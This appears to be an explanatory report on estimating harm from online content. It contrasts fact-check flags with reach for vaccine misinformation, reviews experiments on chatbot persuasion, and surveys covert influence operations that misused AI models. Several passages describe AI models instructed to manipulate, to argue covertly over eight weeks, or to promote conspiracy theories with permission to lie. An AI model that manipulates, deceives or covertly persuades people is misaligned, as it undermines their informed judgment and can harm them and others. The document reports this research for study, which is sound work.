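Flagged links did more damage per view, so the flag predicts the effect of each exposure. That comparison depends partly on the model's predictions, because the team tested only 130 headlines directly. Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, quotes the paper's qualification, "as predicted by our model".

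The flag does not predict total harm. On these estimates, removing every flagged link before anyone saw it would have prevented only about 2% of the damage. In the four-factor formula, the harm m is a missed vaccination for both kinds of story. The flag gives some information about a and d but none about reach (n), which differed far more between the two kinds than the other factors did.

### A better feature to rate

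A fact-checker's flag grades accuracy, so it is not really a severity rating. Meta's *How fact-checking works* lists the categories False, Altered, Partly False and Missing Context, and a harmless falsehood and a deadly one can both get the worst grade. Fact-checkers also choose what to check. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* says that they give priority to provably false claims, so they are unlikely to check an accurate article with an alarming headline.

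Allen and colleagues looked for a better predictor of the damage. They used a regression on the headline experiments to see which features went with a larger drop in vaccination intentions. The only consistent predictor was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. Whether the story came from a low-quality or a mainstream site made no significant difference. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but when the regression included both falsity and implied harm to health, only implied harm remained significant.

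This is good evidence for rating texts, because the raters judged only the headlines and one of their ratings predicted an effect that the researchers measured on other people. The flag probably predicted the effect per view because false stories about vaccines tend to be frightening. A platform that rated how frightening a story was and multiplied that rating by views should do much better than one that looked for falsehoods. But this feature is specific to vaccine stories, so anyone who wanted to rate election stories would have to run new experiments to find out what matters there.

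Rating implied harm would also give a high score to an accurate headline about a serious side effect. Such a headline would lower intentions to vaccinate, and some readers would be right to hesitate. There is no agreement on whether the doctor story is misinformation. Facebook's spokesperson said that it showed how hard misinformation is to define. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, cites the headline as an example of misinformation because it implied a cause without evidence, although it was technically not false.

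Allen and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with free expression and call weighing these values "an extremely challenging normative question" (quoted in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, 2024). In a later opinion article, Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Allen and Rand suggest that researchers could decide what counts as misleading by measuring how content affects relevant beliefs. That would help distinguish accurate warnings, which should leave readers better informed about the risk, from the doctor headline, which probably left many of them worse informed.

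### From intentions to vaccinations

The study measured what people said they would do. Allen and colleagues estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical stories, a figure Allen called "back-of-the-envelope". Since 2.3% of 233 million is about 5.4 million, the estimate presumably allows for people whose intentions changed but whose behaviour would not have.

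Predictions based on vaccination intentions need some allowance for the gap between intentions and behavior. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* describes a trial in which three kinds of encouraging message together raised vaccination intentions by 1.8 percentage points and actual vaccinations by 1.2 points. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056 for intentions and 0.302 for vaccinations). *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions* cites a study by Dai and colleagues in which a two-minute video raised intentions but added nothing to the effect of a reminder text on actual vaccinations.

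People's stated intentions about vaccination distinguish the willing from the hesitant well. In polling by KFF, a health research organisation, 92% of those who said in January 2021 that they would get vaccinated as soon as they could reported six months later that they had received at least one dose. Among those who wanted to "wait and see", the share was about 54%. But this doesn't show whether a headline that makes one person slightly less willing also makes that person less likely to get vaccinated, because the doubt may have passed by the time of the appointment.

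Survey participants also pay more attention than people scrolling through a feed. In the field trial by Dai and colleagues, only 21% of people chose to watch the video. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, Çat, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested pro-vaccine messages in Facebook advertisements that reached nearly 15 million people in six countries. No message beat a placebo advertisement in every country. One message said that most people worldwide were vaccinated or planned to be. Earlier research had found that such messages work, but this one did not meaningfully raise interest in signing up anywhere, and it backfired in Taiwan. Frightening headlines may hold attention better than public health advertisements, but the result is a reason to distrust effects that researchers have measured only in surveys.

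These problems weaken the figure of 3 million more than they weaken the 46-fold difference. If real effects are half as large as survey effects for every story, both totals halve and the ratio stays at 46. The ratio changes only if the error differs between the two kinds of story.

Weighting by views may exaggerate the total effect of the unflagged stories, because it counts a person's tenth frightening story as heavily as the first. Van der Linden and colleagues report that repeating a claim increases belief in it most during the first few exposures, and users saw the unflagged stories far more often than the flagged ones. The weighting can't have exaggerated the effect of the doctor story by much, though, because nearly 54 million different US users saw it, according to Facebook's own report.

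Many outlets covered the doctor's death, so if Facebook had hidden the Tribune's link, some users would have met the same story elsewhere. The link therefore added less harm than its views suggest. The estimate of 3 million partly avoids this problem because it is based on removing all the sceptical links on Facebook together, but people would still have had television and other websites.

The data also cover only links, not videos, photos or text-only posts, so VaccineNation treats the estimated total as a lower bound. The 46-fold difference, however, could be too high or too low. The true difference is smaller if false claims spread mainly through videos and text posts, and larger if frightening but accurate stories do.

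### Did the flag reduce the views?

Flagged links may have had few views because they were flagged. When fact-checkers rate an article false, Facebook shows it lower in users' feeds. The company said in *Hard Questions* (2018) that this cuts future views by more than 80% on average. Allen and colleagues attribute the low exposure to some combination of low initial interest and Facebook's downranking.

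If flagging had cut the views of every flagged link by 80% from the moment of posting, the links would have had roughly 43.5 million views without it. The 46-fold difference would then shrink to about ninefold, and the doctor story alone would still have had more views than all the flagged links combined. Flagging would have had to prevent about 98% of the flagged links' views to explain the whole difference.

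The real reduction was probably much smaller than 80%, because flags come late. In an email reported in the Durango Herald, a Facebook manager told fact-checkers that a false rating routinely took more than three days, by which time a story has usually had most of its views. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) compared stories that the news agency AFP fact-checked with similar ones that its fact-checkers had proposed but did not check. Fact-checking reduced circulation on Facebook by about 8%, and only ratings of "False" had any effect. If the reduction was the same in early 2021, the difference would still be about 42-fold. However, Facebook sometimes shows suspected misinformation lower in the feed before anyone has reviewed it, and it banned false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, so it may have suppressed some links in ways that neither calculation covers.

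The same difficulty arises whenever people act on a rating. If doctors saved every patient with a high risk score, the score would appear not to predict death, even if it was accurate. To the extent that flagging kept false stories from spreading, the small total harm they did is not evidence that flags predict harm poorly. But most of the difference between flagged and unflagged stories remains after any plausible correction, and no flag limited the spread of the stories that did most of the damage.

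### A check against actual vaccinations

van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2024), in *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential for intervention*, a commentary in the same issue of Science, also attribute the larger effect of the unflagged stories to their greater reach. Independent evidence that online content affects vaccination itself comes from Twitter. Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024), in *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, point out that Allen and colleagues extrapolated from experiments on headlines, and they use records of actual vaccinations in US counties instead.

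They trained a classifier to recognise antivaccine tweets and found 2.2 million among the 26 million tweets they could place in a county. They estimated each county's exposure from how much antivaccine content other counties produced and how often local users retweeted people there. Then they fitted an epidemic model in which exposure could make willing people unwilling. They estimated that antivaccine tweets led about 750,000 people to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021 (95% credible interval 572,000 to 926,000). When they shuffled the exposure figures among counties, the relationship disappeared.

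The paper also estimates that at least 29,000 additional infections and 430 additional deaths followed. These figures are slightly too high for the paper's method, apparently because they include cases that vaccination would not have prevented. Applying the paper's rates of vaccine effectiveness gives about 27,000 infections and 400 deaths among the people who refused. The true total could still be larger, because the estimate leaves out anyone those people infected.

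This evidence is observational, and the causal conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing affected both a county's vaccine supply and its exposure to antivaccine tweets. Bollenbacher and colleagues also did not compare flagged with unflagged content, so their work supports the claim that online content reduces vaccination but doesn't test the 46-fold difference. The classifier's labels, weighted by an estimate of who saw the tweets, did help to predict how many people got vaccinated, even though the classifier was only modestly accurate. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.74.

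### Ratings without view counts

A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, and no public counter shows how many other people received something similar. The closest equivalent of a Facebook link is a class of replies, such as all those that suggest bromide as a substitute for table salt. Only the chatbot's operator could count these, and it would first have to group replies that make the same suggestion in different words. Outsiders can use the query shares that Yu and colleagues took from WildChat as a rough proxy, but the categories are much too broad to isolate the bromide replies. Readership is easier to measure when someone publishes AI-written text, as in covert influence campaigns, because public posts often have view counts.

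Researchers can measure the per-exposure effect of a chatbot's replies much as Allen and colleagues did for headlines, and they have done so for AI persuasion. But Facebook mostly shows stories to people who did not ask for them, whereas a chatbot user has asked a question and may be about to act on the answer. An experiment that shows replies to randomly chosen people could therefore underestimate the effect on people who would have asked. Filters also distort the record of a chatbot's effects more than flags distort Facebook's, because a filter can block a reply before anyone reads it. The replies with the worst ratings may therefore have no observable effects.

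Judge models' ratings also depend on how much of a text they see. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the framing of Chinese news headlines changed the severity ratings of four language models, and that supplying the article reduced this bias by 54% to 80%. The full article is clearly better for judging whether a story is accurate, but it may be worse for predicting the story's effect, since most people who saw the doctor story on Facebook probably never read past the headline. A judge model given the whole article would see the statement that nobody had linked the death to the vaccine, and might well rate the story as mild. Chatbot users may likewise act on the first line of a long reply and miss the warning at the end.

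To rank its problems by total harm, an operator could sample its logs at random, use a judge model to sort the replies into classes, and run experiments on the most common classes that carry some risk. If it reviewed only the replies rated most severe, it would be doing what the fact-checkers did when they looked for the falsest stories.

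## Experiments on how far AI-written arguments change minds

A polite argument against raising the minimum wage would presumably score zero in all four of Microsoft's harm categories, but it can still change what people think. Researchers have run a series of randomised experiments to measure how far each exposure to an AI-written argument changes people's minds, using texts that severity ratings hardly distinguish.

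Goldstein and colleagues ran an early experiment, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Some participants read articles from real covert propaganda campaigns, and others read articles on the same themes written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Among people who read no article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim. Agreement was 23 points higher (47.4%) among those who read the real propaganda and 19 points higher (43.5%) among those who read GPT-3's version. For a propagandist who already employed writers, GPT-3's articles would have been slightly less persuasive than the ones those writers produced. Any added harm would have come from GPT-3's low cost, which lets the same budget produce more articles and reach more readers.

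### Chatbots against advertisements and debaters

Newer experiments mostly use conversations, because a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in Science, 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points further in conversation than with a single written message, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that a conversation moved opinion by about 10 points and a message by about 7.

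Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a Nature commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025). Extra training aimed at persuasion also made some chatbots up to 51% more convincing, the London School of Economics reports in *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, some people watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement in which an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that argued the same side, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised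 support by 13.5 percentage points, and the four chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8).

On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. This comparison is weaker than the one on immigration because the advertisement failed to load, so the team adapted an estimate from an earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). That study used an older model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Even on immigration, the chatbots' advantage is per person, not per minute of attention. The typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, which takes much longer than watching a short video.

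The chatbots in the first experiment never refused to argue the assigned side. Their safeguards evidently did not classify political advocacy as dangerous, and a content filter probably wouldn't either.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human competition. It used 18,978 text conversations to compare AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. Of the participants who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported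 it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The same team also measured behaviour. After a conversation with AI or with canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

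### Facts, whether true or false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, arguments packed with facts and evidence persuaded people most. The researchers checked nearly half a million claims for accuracy, and LSE reports that arguments containing more information tended to be less accurate.

To test the role of information, Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the length and speed of human debaters, who wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each. Without these limits, AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and eliminated AI's 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it.

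Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Because this figure is based on group averages, we can't use it to judge how well a count of claims would predict the effect of one conversation. The number of accurate claims explained 75%. Within conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

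*Just the Facts* (2026), which tested a chatbot that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, supports the view that evidence matters more than length. The chatbot's persuasive effect dropped sharply when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Telling it to be brief cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 and the number of claims by about a third. This made no credible difference to the effect, so the effect cannot depend simply on the number of claims.

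Asking a model to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive, either. Chen, Kalla and Le reused the information prompt that had worked best in the Science experiments and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. With GPT-4.1, the information prompt reduced the effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Persuading people to act may also depend on different factors than changing their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise that work as showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at moving people to act.

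Severity ratings can't predict the differences in how far the arguments for in-state tuition changed minds. The arguments would all score at or near zero, whether they came from Claude, Grok or the advocate in the video, yet their effects ranged from 13.5 to 22.4 points. A count of claims might predict them better for some models and some outcomes, but it would have to be tested again for each, much as with the frightening vaccine headlines.

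If true and false claims persuade equally well, an accuracy rating would not predict how far a political argument moves people either. It would still help show whether the people who changed their minds ended up better or worse informed. In the four-factor formula, accuracy is therefore more useful for estimating the size of the harm, m, than the chance of success.

### What remains after months

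Most experiments measure opinion within minutes of the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also measured it a month later, when between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 rated the political issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The table compares these results with the earlier ones and shows how much AI added beyond the alternative.

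| Comparison | AI | Alternative | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 articles and real propaganda | 19.1 | 23.0 | −3.9 |
| Chatbots and a campaign video, on tuition | 20.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AI and human persuaders, immediately | 12.9 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| AI and human persuaders, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

(The first two rows give changes in the share of people who agree, and the last two give changes in average agreement on a 100-point scale. The numbers are comparable within a row but not between the two pairs.)

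About a seventh of AI's effect remained. The remaining effect of the human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus, about four and a half months after the first. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation.

The small effect that remains still matters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers. But multiplying the immediate effect by the number of users will overstate the lasting change in opinion several times over.

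Whether the decay reduces harm depends on when people act. The donors in the charity experiment gave their money straight after the conversation, before the effect faded. Similarly, someone persuaded by a chatbot to stop taking a medicine that evening could be harmed even if they would probably have changed their mind months later. Decay protects people most against harms that require a belief to last, such as a change in how they vote many months later. Even then, the follow-up measured the effects of only a few conversations, so it is not known whether regular conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect.

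### Forced and chosen exposure

Researchers pay survey participants to engage with an argument. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations on political issues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers say such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A chatbot user can change the subject or close the window, and most people never ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics.

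Chen, Kalla and colleagues use a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Put as a formula:

average change in the population = share who receive the message × average change among those who receive it

The first term is close to 1 in a survey experiment, but it may be tiny in ordinary life. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in Science, says that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The figure is second-hand, but it allows a rough calculation. If 0.9% of people take part and AI moves their opinions by 12.9 points, the average across all 8,000 moves by 0.12 points. Once the effect has decayed to 1.9 points, the average change is 0.02. An advertisement with half the immediate effect, watched by a tenth of the population, would initially move the average more than five times as far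 as the chatbot.

The best evidence on chosen exposure comes from a field experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
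- A control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a two-way version of the policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Its effect was about 11 times as large on the first measure and 21 times as large on the second, which goes against the intuition that a hidden persuader with two months to work is more dangerous than an open one with a single conversation.

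One possible explanation is that the policy rarely came up, so few users met the covert arguments. Another is that users met them often, but arguments that have to pass unnoticed in a conversation about something else are weak. An average shift of 1 point could mean that about one user in 21 received a covert argument and it worked as well as an open conversation, or that every user received one and moved by only 1 point on average. We can't work out from the average alone how many users received a covert argument or how much it moved them.

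Secrecy itself probably did little to make the chatbot more persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. An open persuader can therefore present its full case with no obvious loss of influence, while a hidden one has to wait for a chance to bring up its arguments.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for average opinion on a policy that people seldom discuss with a chatbot. The conclusion applies less well to people who ask for advice and intend to follow it, since they may be easier to persuade than paid participants.

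People who choose to listen could also be harder to persuade, if they mostly seek out arguments they already accept. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the assigned position and only 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable. The researchers note that this may partly be because people who already agree have less room to change. A forced-exposure experiment can therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect on willing listeners, even if it clearly overstates how many people would listen.

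In most experiments, someone has also told the model to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models explicitly instructed to argue a side changed people's opinions, but the same models had no detectable effect when they answered normally. The confidence interval ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Other work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite suggests that ordinary exchanges can shift political views, so the question is unsettled. If the null result is typical, though, the main concern is whoever writes the model's instructions.

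Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world. That is unsurprising given the calculation above, but a lack of visible effects is weak evidence that none exist, because nobody could detect a shift of a tenth of a point in an election result. Covert influence campaigns provide a better test because their posts often have view counts.

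### Scores for manipulation

None of these experiments reports a correlation between toxicity or severity scores and how far people changed their minds. The nearest equivalent is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which tests manipulation scores.

Nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In each, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant for or against a public policy. One version was told to use manipulative techniques. The other was given no such instruction and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

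A judge model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. If such scores predicted persuasion, the version with more than three times the rate of manipulative replies should have been clearly more effective.

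Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change in the intended direction, while maligning a group of people or casting doubt on the participant's surroundings was associated with more belief change. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. They also don't show what effect the cues had. A model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would be associated with less belief change even if it helped a little.

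Manipulative instructions did sometimes help in the study's other experiments. In those on investment choices, the model with these instructions strengthened more people's existing preferences than the other version did. In those on food supplements, it reversed more people's preferences. The judge model did not score these conversations because the team had validated it only on policy discussions, so the results do not directly test its scores. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well the manipulation works, and they recommend measuring the two separately.

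The result is also indirect evidence against toxicity scores. A rater looking for hostile or alarming language would be more likely to notice an appeal to fear than a calm list of statistics. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear were associated with less persuasion, while in the work by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuaders who made the most factual claims changed minds the most. Toxicity scores might therefore correlate negatively with persuasion among political arguments. Researchers could easily test this by running a standard toxicity classifier over conversations with recorded changes in opinion.

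### When persuasion counts as harm

Changing someone's opinion about college tuition does not injure them, and some persuasion does good. The same ability could serve a propagandist, but it has also raised money for children and talked people out of conspiracy theories. An experiment that finds a large persuasive effect measures something closer to a × d than to H, and m may be zero or even negative.

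*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar distinction and describe two kinds of harm from manipulation. Manipulation always causes "process harm", even when it fails, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. It causes "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is against the person's own interests. A score for manipulative cues could therefore measure process harm well but predict outcome harm poorly.

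That account of outcomes is slightly too narrow for downstream harm because it leaves out other people. A parent who refuses a child's vaccination after a misleading conversation may not be harmed, but the child could be. Persuasion counts as downstream harm when it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, and that action injures them or anyone else. Political persuasion is harder to classify. Winning votes with good arguments is ordinary politics, but changing an election result with invented facts would harm even people who never read them.

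Whether an argument persuades or manipulates also depends on how well people can check the reasons it gives. The near-zero correlation between false claims and suspicion suggests that they often can't, at least when a chatbot produces dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour. Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresenting information as manipulation, but none of their eight cues covers an invented statistic. A judge model looking for those cues could fail to flag a false argument that is calm and well organised, and so could a severity rater.

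*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Several leading models with standard safeguards and permission to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People also rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative, and came away with greater trust in AI, so their ratings would have been a misleading guide to harm.

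Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and later corrections reversed its effect on participants' beliefs. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. Conversations against a conspiracy theory improved the posts considerably, while conversations in favour of one had little effect on them. If real posts follow the same pattern, the false beliefs would spread less, and do less total harm, than the change in individual opinion suggests.

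## Covert influence campaigns and the people they reached

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, which had close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as American users. US investigators concluded that the campaign aimed to help Donald Trump and deepen divisions among voters. People rather than AI wrote the posts, as with the vaccine stories on Facebook. But researchers could later compare what individual voters had seen with how they voted, which is rarely possible for a covert campaign.

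### Russian tweets in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a survey of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. Respondents answered questions in April and late October 2016, and after the election they reported how they had voted. The team collected eight months of posts from every account the respondents followed, 1.2 billion in total, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as part of foreign campaigns. The team counted a post as an exposure if it could have appeared in a respondent's timeline, whether or not the respondent read it.

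A small share of people had most of the exposure to the campaign. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russian posts in their timelines, but 1% of the respondents had 70% of the exposures, and 10% had 98%. The paper's totals imply that about 15 people had some 30,000 Russian posts each, while the least exposed 90% averaged about ten in eight months. Even in the last month of the campaign, when the Russian accounts were most active, the average respondent's timeline had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

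The posts also went mostly to people who already agreed with them. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure changed more between April and October. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight political issues or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. For 17 of 18 such outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A modest effect is still possible. For comparison, the covert chatbot in the eight-week field experiment shifted attitudes by only 0.034.

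The estimated change in voting was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favour. This interval applies to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If each switch counts twice, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it, the upper end comes to about 0.3 points across the electorate (0.78 × 2 × 0.21). That is less than the 0.77 points by which Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin, and she would have needed to win other states too.

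Exposure was not random, so the study can't firmly establish cause and effect. It also covers only posts on Twitter, not hacking or other platforms. Still, it is good evidence that a campaign can reach many people and have only a very small effect on votes.

### A scale for spread

Investigators rarely have survey data like these, so they often grade a campaign by how far it travelled. Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the research firm Graphika, proposed a scale for this in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* describes its six categories:

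| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

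The wording of the posts doesn't affect the grade unless they call for violence, which puts an operation in the top category however few people see it. Brookings presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour, so it is also a proxy, but one based on reach rather than content.

OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse of its models in 2024, and it grades many of the influence operations it finds on the Breakout Scale. The grades below come from its reports *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026).

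| Operation | Content | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | Comments and cartoons from China criticising US tariffs and technology policy | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Posts from Russia promoting a supposed think tank | Low 3 |
| Fish Food | Pro-Russian posts, many for the Rybar network | High 3 |
| No Bell | Pro-Russian articles about African politics, many under the name of an academic who probably doesn't exist | Low 4 |
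| Trolling Stone | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low 4 |

A higher grade doesn't always mean more readers, because the scale records which barriers an operation crossed rather than how many people it reached. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten reactions per post, but the operation reached Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but Fish Food stayed in Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet amplify its content.

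### Six tweets from one prompt

Fish Food comes close to an experiment on the difference between content and reach. Its operators mostly prompted ChatGPT in Russian, asking for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. The posts praised Russia and its allies, criticised Ukraine and accused Western countries of foreign interference. Some posts appeared under Rybar's name, and others on accounts with no declared connection to it.

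In one case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI's investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably explain the difference better than the use of AI does. Better wording is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views, even if the operators gave the best tweet to the biggest account. All six tweets would presumably get about the same severity rating.

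The operation's main user also asked for help with much more alarming documents, including a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large events. Another prompt described a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. A rater would surely judge these plans more severe than the tweets, but the investigators found no matching activity on the ground. The plans may have been unsuccessful sales pitches.

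Content ratings have a major advantage over the Breakout Scale because a developer can use them before anyone posts the content, while the scale only grades content after it is posted. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article about researchers who tested chatbots before the US elections. Several of the chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. A developer can block such a picture when a user requests it.

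An early refusal may not prevent anything. In October 2025 a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. In the four-factor formula, d was small because the user had other tools. Reach was also small. In late November, none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. By the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so the low reach partly reflects enforcement, as it may have for flagged vaccine stories.

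Fish Food also suggests a way to estimate reach in advance. A platform can see an account's follower count before the account posts, so it could combine that count with a measure of persuasive effect, much as researchers weighted the vaccine stories by views. The model's developer usually can't do this, because it doesn't know which account will publish the text.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Russia started new online operations before the November 2026 US midterms, and some used AI-generated disinformation, according to a New York Times report relayed in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms*. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that China and Iran were active too. Foreign operators had already used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns elsewhere, but as of mid-October it wasn't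 clear whether they were doing so against the midterms.

Much of the AI content that researchers could count was open, domestic advertising. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites the Wesleyan Media Project's count of 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One advertisement showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Spending is a rough guide to exposure, but it doesn't show whether the advertisements changed any votes.

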